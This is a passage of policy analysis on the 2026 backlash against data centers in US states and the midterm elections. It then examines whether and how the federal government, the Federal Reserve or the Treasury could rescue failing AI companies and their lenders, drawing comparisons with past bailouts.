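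Legislators in 41 states introduced more than 300 bills on the harms of data centers in 2026, almost twice as many as the year before, according to CBPP. Many dealt with household energy costs, grid stability and the secrecy of deals with developers. Some legislators also tried to limit tax subsidies.

Governors went further than the legislatures in several states. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in July, and industry advocates feared it would embolden Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, restricted data center development by executive order after his proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new projects that month to check that they complied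 with the rules, and Trump called the pause a mistake.

The politics of data centers shifted quickly in Maine. Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but in November the state elected a governor, Hannah Pingree, who had called for a pause. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that communities around the country turned to ballot measures after Mills's veto. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles (Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

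### Did data centers decide the midterms?

Yardeni writes that Democrats swept Congress in the 3 November elections "surfing on a huge wave of voter hostility toward new data centers." Local ballot results also showed this hostility. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures to restrict data centers across 10 states. *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1* (Merino, 2026) reported the day after the vote that 40 of them were on track to pass. In Ohio, all ten cities and villages backed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio passed their measures, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

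Towns where people are already angry are the most likely to hold such a vote, so those results don't show how the whole country feels. But wins by wide margins in nearly every vote are still hard to dismiss.

The claim that this hostility carried Democrats to power is much less certain. Data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, according to the Associated Press report *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) welcomed the results but cautioned that statewide or national victories rarely depend on one issue. Voters were also worried about grocery and gas prices, corruption in the administration and violence by immigration agents.

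The parties didn't divide neatly over data centers. Abbott paused projects in Texas and lost to a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him on it, then changed his position and won. Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races had been called supported tighter rules or restrictions. Many losing candidates did too, so the position can't explain much about who won.

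Data centers probably helped Democrats by giving them a concrete example of rising costs. Candidates often linked data centers to electricity bills and affordability. Campaigns of all kinds spent over $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats spending more than three times as much as Republicans. No Democrat had won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986 until Clayton Tucker did in November, and he called his promise to fight data centers critical to the win. His explanation is plausible because ranchers feared for their water supply, though candidates' accounts of why they won deserve some skepticism.

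The industry's political spending achieved little. Ruddock reports that groups linked to the political fund Leading the Future spent millions of dollars on races around the country. The fund's donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Yardeni was therefore right about the mood but probably wrong about how much it affected the result. This may not matter much for the build-out, because the winners made their promises regardless of voters' main reason for choosing them.

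### What the new officials can do

Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto any federal crackdown. The states are harder for him to stop. Twelve of the 34 governors elected supported bans or moratoriums on data centers, and Democrats took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where developers have been especially active. In Georgia they also won control of the commission that regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. That commission can decide how to split the cost of new power plants between data centers and households.

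Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal power to override state moratoriums and should use it quickly. Any attempt would probably go to court, since states have long controlled land use. It would also reverse the administration's earlier position. When Trump ordered his staff in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI rules, he told them to leave most state rules on data-center infrastructure alone.

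The companies have started to bargain. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, accepted that the winners would want to keep their promises but warned that host communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Crowley was already discussing milder measures, such as requiring developers to disclose their water and energy use and to win a community's support before a project proceeds.

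A moratorium might benefit lenders with loans on finished data centers, because a limit on new supply helps keep rents up. But a lender to a project still being planned could be left with land, a deposit on power equipment and a borrower that still owes interest.

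## Would the US government rescue AI companies, and could it?

### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025, eleven months before AI shares fell, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company wanted banks, private equity firms and the government to help finance its data centers, with Washington providing a "backstop" or "guarantee," according to Newsio (2025). Chips lose value quickly, so lenders charge high interest on loans secured by them. A full federal guarantee would make such loans about as safe as Treasury bonds.

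Friar soon backed away from the remark, saying the word "backstop" had muddied the point. On 6 November David Sacks, Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and that "if one fails, others will take its place." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," as Tom's Hardware (2025) reported. A day later, anonymous officials said a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

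Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. OpenAI had already asked in writing for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure and, in October 2025, for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Other companies could have used those programs too, but OpenAI would have been one of the main beneficiaries. Warren asked the White House whether it was planning a backstop and got no reply, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

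Sacks's reason also covers only part of the problem. If OpenAI failed, its users could switch to Claude or Gemini within days, but that wouldn't repay the lenders who had financed data centers for OpenAI. Later that month Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that the country "can't afford to go backwards." *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, treats that phrase as a hint of a rescue, but it could equally have been an argument for lighter regulation.

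### What Washington has said since

In an interview published on 1 October 2026, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI labs. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) adds in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent of the company in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

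In September, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent refused the labs a "liability shield", meaning protection from legal responsibility for harm done by AI (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October he denied that AI debt was a systemic problem. Neither statement rules out a rescue if he turns out to be wrong about the debt.

House Democrats have been more specific. On 28 October Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies or financial firms exposed to them. The text (Casar, 2026) opposes tools including Fed emergency loans, debt guarantees and direct injections of capital. It also calls for executives who broke the law to give up what they bought with the proceeds, including yachts and survival bunkers. The resolution is nonbinding and would not change existing law, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts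 for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won the House, or sooner if possible.

Some conservatives agree. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to embrace the idea. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) accused Republicans of leading the country back toward "too big to fail."

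Opposition this broad makes a rescue less likely, but that opposition could collapse in a financial panic. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down a $700 billion bailout fund for the banks. The Dow fell 778 points that day, and the House passed an amended version four days later.

### What the Federal Reserve can do

The Fed can act faster than Congress because it can create the money it lends. In an emergency, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend beyond the banks it normally deals with. In 2008 it used this power for several broad lending programs. It also gave tailored help to AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America, which it considered too big to fail. *Federal Reserve*, a history of this emergency lending, describes that help as more controversial than the broad programs.

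Congress tightened the Fed's emergency lending rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed can now make these loans only through a program with broad-based eligibility, meaning at least five companies must qualify, and only to provide cash to the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* lists further conditions, including that borrowers be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere and pledge enough collateral to protect taxpayers. The Treasury secretary must approve each program in advance.

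If CoreWeave were about to miss a payment, the Fed couldn't set up a program for CoreWeave alone, or one designed to take bad assets off its books, under the rule it adopted to carry out the act (Federal Reserve, 2015). It also couldn't get around this by putting five failing neoclouds into one program, which the rule aims to prevent, according to a letter to Senator David Vitter (Federal Reserve, 2015). Once CoreWeave had generally stopped paying its undisputed debts, it would count as insolvent and couldn't borrow from any Fed program under the rule.

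These rules restrict the Fed less than they appear to. Michel (2015) argued in *Dodd–Frank’s Title XI Does Not End Federal Reserve Bailouts* that the Fed could still rescue firms, and events in 2020 partly supported this. On 23 March 2020, as the pandemic shut down the economy, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Credit spreads fell almost at once, although the Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds.

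The 2020 bond program was meant mainly for companies that had good credit ratings before the pandemic. On the same terms, Microsoft would qualify but CoreWeave would not. The Treasury also agreed to absorb the first losses using money from Congress, and a law passed that December restricts it from using its own emergency fund to repeat the program. Whether the Fed had the legal power to run some of the 2020 programs is still disputed.

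The Fed could more easily help investors who hold AI debt. In 2009 and again in 2020, it lent to investors who pledged securities built from pools of loans. If it accepted securities built from data-center debt, an insurer could pledge $100 million of them and borrow $90 million. If their value then fell to $70 million, the insurer could hand them over instead of repaying, as the earlier terms allowed. The insurer would lose $10 million and the public would lose $20 million. AI companies would find it easier to borrow, even without receiving Fed loans themselves, because their lenders would have less to lose.

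### Treasury money, loans, contracts and shares

The Treasury's main emergency reserve is the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in the 1930s to steady the dollar. In 2008 the Treasury used it to guarantee money market funds, and Congress then banned that use. The fund can still support Fed programs for banks, as it did in March 2023, when the Treasury pledged $25 billion from it to cover losses on one such program after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Regulators would now need Congress's approval to repeat their broad 2008 guarantee of bank debt, and a guarantee of AI companies' debt would almost certainly need a new law.

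Federal loan programs can back large loans with a small appropriation, because Congress has to set aside only the loss that an agency expects on a guarantee, not the whole loan. If an agency guarantees an $8 billion loan with a 20 percent chance of default, and expects to lose 40 percent of the money in a default, it needs $640 million. If it puts the chance of default at 5 percent, it needs only $160 million. An agency that is too optimistic can take on a large risk with little money set aside. But the law limits each program to a particular purpose, and the Energy Department's loans are meant for energy projects. They could pay for a data center's power plant but probably not for a neocloud's chips.

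The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of commercial ones. It also allows loans and guarantees for industries that defense depends on, though Congress still has to fund them. In November the Washington Post reported that defense secretary Pete Hegseth and others had discussed using the act to pressure Nvidia's board into bringing back Jensen Huang. The act doesn't let a president choose a company's executives, but an official told the Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). A forced shift would cost Nvidia money. The Pentagon says the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

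The Pentagon could help more quietly by renting computing power that nobody else wanted. It already buys computing, so a rescue could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary contract. A large rescue would still need money from Congress each year.

The government could also take shares in AI companies. It was able to take its stake in Intel without a new law because it converted grants that Congress had already approved. OpenAI has no such grants to convert. If OpenAI gave the government 5 percent of its shares, it would gain a powerful shareholder but no cash. Lenders might still find that reassuring, because the government would lose money and be embarrassed if a company it partly owned failed.

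AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that tax breaks, investments and sales deals already amount to a bailout. But the institute defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, and most of this support went to an industry that was growing quickly. The support is closer to a subsidy, which can make a later collapse worse without promising a rescue.

### Why AIG got help and WorldCom did not

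The table compares four cases from the last two American busts.

| Case | What the government did | Shareholders | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks, 2008–09 | Bought shares and guaranteed new debt | Kept a smaller share of most banks | Got paid in full at most banks |
| AIG, 2008 | Lent $85 billion at first and took 79.9 percent of the company | Lost almost everything | Got paid in full |
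| General Motors and Chrysler, 2008–09 | Lent money and paid for their bankruptcies | Lost everything | Took heavy losses |
| WorldCom, 2002 | Nothing | Lost everything | Bondholders got about 36 cents on the dollar |

The banks had the strongest claim to a rescue because their creditors could withdraw their money overnight, and one bank's failure could bring down others that had lent to it.

The insurer AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. When rating agencies downgraded AIG, those banks could demand billions of dollars in cash within days. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt the same week, and officials feared that AIG's failure would pass the mortgage losses back to the banks. Officials paid the banks' claims in full, partly because they had no quick way to make the banks take losses.

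The carmakers posed little danger to the financial system. A bankrupt company normally borrows to keep operating while it reorganizes, but by early 2009 private lenders wouldn't supply the tens of billions of dollars needed. The carmakers also shared many parts suppliers, so a shutdown at General Motors might have stopped production at Ford. After the Senate blocked a rescue, President George W. Bush lent them money from the bank bailout fund, which many in Congress had never intended for carmakers. The government put about $80 billion into the industry and lost more than $9 billion.

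WorldCom found private money to operate in bankruptcy, and its customers' calls kept going through. It emerged in 2004 as MCI, and Verizon later bought it. Another carrier, Global Crossing, had spent well over $10 billion on its fiber-optic network. A Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized business for $250 million.

The government stepped in when a company's failure would have hurt others within days and no private party could take over. Jobs and votes were also reasons, at least in the rescue of the carmakers. A data center, like a fiber-optic network, can keep running while its owners and lenders fight over it. But if many AI companies failed at once, private money to keep them running might be as scarce as it was in 2009.

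### Who would need saving?

The earlier example of a data-center vehicle shows how much the form of a rescue matters. The owners put in $2 billion and the lenders $8 billion. The tenant then left, and the data center was worth only $6 billion. The government could respond in several ways, all of which would keep the computers running.

| Response | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Taxpayers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
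| None; a company buys the data center for $6 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing |
| The government buys it for $6 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing, if the price is right |
| The government guarantees the loan | $2 billion | nothing | $2 billion |
| The government rents it at the old rent | nothing | nothing | $4 billion |

The loss is $4 billion in every case, and the rescue changes only who bears it. Officials can protect the facility without protecting its investors.

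The government would be unlikely to rescue a vehicle like this for its own sake. The vehicle has few employees, and its building and power connection should attract a buyer. The government would worry only if the lenders, mostly insurers and private credit funds, were in serious trouble, and it would then probably help the lenders.

A failed neocloud would be similar but larger. Its shareholders would lose first, then its lenders. Its customers would want the computers to stay on, and Chapter 11 bankruptcy suits this situation because it lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Microsoft or Meta could buy the data centers, though in a general bust every buyer would be short of cash and would pay less. A rescue of CoreWeave would mainly benefit its lenders, who charged high interest for taking this risk.

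An AI lab owns few buildings, so its failure would hurt its investors, who include Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, and the companies that rent computers to it. Warren's office counted nearly $1.4 trillion in commitments by OpenAI over eight years, an average of about $175 billion a year, compared with recent revenue of about $50 billion. Honoring those contracts with public money would be very expensive, and much of the benefit would go to suppliers such as Oracle.

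Keeping the models running would cost far less. A richer company could buy them and hire the staff, if competition regulators allowed it. The government would care who the buyer was, but it can block a foreign purchase on security grounds without paying anything. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. It is normal for most startups, but few have owed other companies this much.

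A hyperscaler looks unlikely to fail, except perhaps Oracle, but such a failure would do the most damage. Pension funds and insurers own its bonds, and many financing vehicles depend on its leases and guarantees. Hospitals, banks and federal agencies run their software on its computers. The few companies that could afford to buy all of it would be its direct competitors. Its computers could still keep running during bankruptcy, much as airlines keep flying while they reorganize.

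If the whole bond market froze, the Fed could argue for a broad program that lent to creditworthy companies. A hyperscaler would probably qualify, and the loans would protect its shareholders as well as its lenders. The law therefore makes it easier to help hyperscalers than weaker AI companies, which are more likely to need help.

### Do lenders expect a rescue?

If lenders shared Yardeni's belief that the industry's protectors in government would step in when companies failed, they would charge weak borrowers only slightly more than strong ones. Lenders treated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies created by Congress, this way before 2008. The two companies had very little capital, but they usually borrowed at rates well under a percentage point above the Treasury's because lenders assumed that the government would pay if they couldn't, as it did in September 2008.

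Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default, by contrast, cost about 10 percent of the insured amount a year in mid-October. If lenders lose 60 percent of their money in a default, that price limits how confident they can be of a rescue. An even chance of rescue fits the price only if CoreWeave's yearly risk of running out of money is one in three, as in the earlier example. A 75 percent chance fits only if that risk is two in three. A 90 percent chance can't fit, because even if CoreWeave were certain to run out of money within a year, the insurance would be worth only 6 percent.

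So lenders probably put the chance that Washington would repay CoreWeave's debts well below half. The timing also fits, because insuring those debts cost far more on 12 October than at the end of June, even though Trump's remark about taking stakes in AI labs had appeared on 1 October.

The prices are weak evidence of whether lenders expect other kinds of rescue. Lenders might expect the government to help only the hyperscalers, whose spreads are already low because they are rich. They might expect it to let CoreWeave go bankrupt and then save the banks and insurers that lost money on it. That expectation would hold down the banks' and insurers' borrowing costs but have little effect on CoreWeave's. Or they might expect help only after dozens of failures, too late for CoreWeave's bondholders.

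### What a guarantee would encourage

A hypothetical data center costs $10 billion to build and has an even chance of being worth $14 billion or $4 billion. On average it is worth $9 billion, so nobody should build it. The owners have $2 billion and need to borrow the other $8 billion.

Without a guarantee, lenders will get back only $4 billion if things go badly, so to break even they have to ask for $12 billion if things go well. The owners would then be investing $2 billion for an even chance of getting $2 billion back, which is worth $1 billion on average, so they don't build.

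With a federal guarantee, lenders will accept repayment of $8 billion, ignoring interest. The owners now have an even chance of receiving $6 billion, worth $3 billion on average, so they build the data center. They expect to gain $1 billion while taxpayers expect to lose $2 billion, so the guarantee leads to a project that loses the country $1 billion on average.

Wiping out the shareholders in a rescue would not solve this, because the lenders' lack of caution makes the project possible. Verret (2023) cites the economist Lawrence White, who makes this point about Bear Stearns. In March 2008 the Fed helped JPMorgan buy the investment bank. The deal protected Bear Stearns's creditors, though its shareholders lost heavily. White argues that Lehman Brothers then increased its borrowing significantly.

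Lehman's accounts don't support that part of the argument. Its assets fell from about 32 times its capital at the end of February 2008 to 24 times at the end of May, or about 26 times if the roughly $50 billion it was hiding with an accounting device is included. The rescue may instead have done harm by leading Lehman's creditors and possible buyers to expect that the government would step in again.

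A rule that governments break in emergencies doesn't prevent moral hazard either. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) wants Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. Lenders will believe such a commitment only if the consequences of refusing a bailout would be bearable. Casar's resolution is most believable on AI companies, which can go through bankruptcy, and less so in rejecting special help for insolvent financial firms exposed to AI, because in a bad enough bust those might include large banks.

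Fuller disclosure and limits on bank lending would reduce the damage that an AI company's failure could do to its lenders. This would make a government refusal to rescue the company more credible.

### Tight budgets and rivalry with China

Vamvakidis and Wu say high debt, inflation and borrowing costs limit governments' room to respond to a shock. US federal debt held by the public has risen from about 35 percent of GDP in 2007 to around 100 percent now. The 2008 bailout fund was nearly 5 percent of GDP. The same share today would be about $1.5 trillion, and borrowing it at a 5 percent yield would cost $75 billion a year in interest.

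Tight budgets would limit general support for the economy more than they would limit a rescue. In November 2026 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the government would provide no fiscal support for the economy as a whole if a bust came within two years, because the White House and Congress wouldn't be able to agree on it. Jason Furman, discussing the same kind of support, was less sure, since Trump acted aggressively during the pandemic and might like to sign stimulus checks, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026).

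Loans and guarantees need less money up front, and borrowers often repay what they owe. After 2008, the government got back more from the banks than it had put into them. Inflation wouldn't necessarily stop the Fed from lending either. In March 2023, it opened an emergency lending program for banks and raised interest rates ten days later.

The best reason to expect some kind of rescue is competition with China. Trump said he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, and Cook reports that the administration feared his absence would set the country back in that competition. An administration that will intervene over one executive would probably also try to keep a leading AI lab from shutting down.

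But the rivalry with China is over chips, data centers, models and skilled people, all of which can survive a bankruptcy. China gains nothing when a private credit fund loses money on a data center that a new American owner keeps running. The strategic argument therefore supports buying the computers or finding the lab a new owner, but gives little reason to repay the old lenders. In a panic, officials may not have time to separate saving the assets from repaying the lenders. They didn't separate the two when they rescued AIG, and the banks that had bought protection from it were paid in full.
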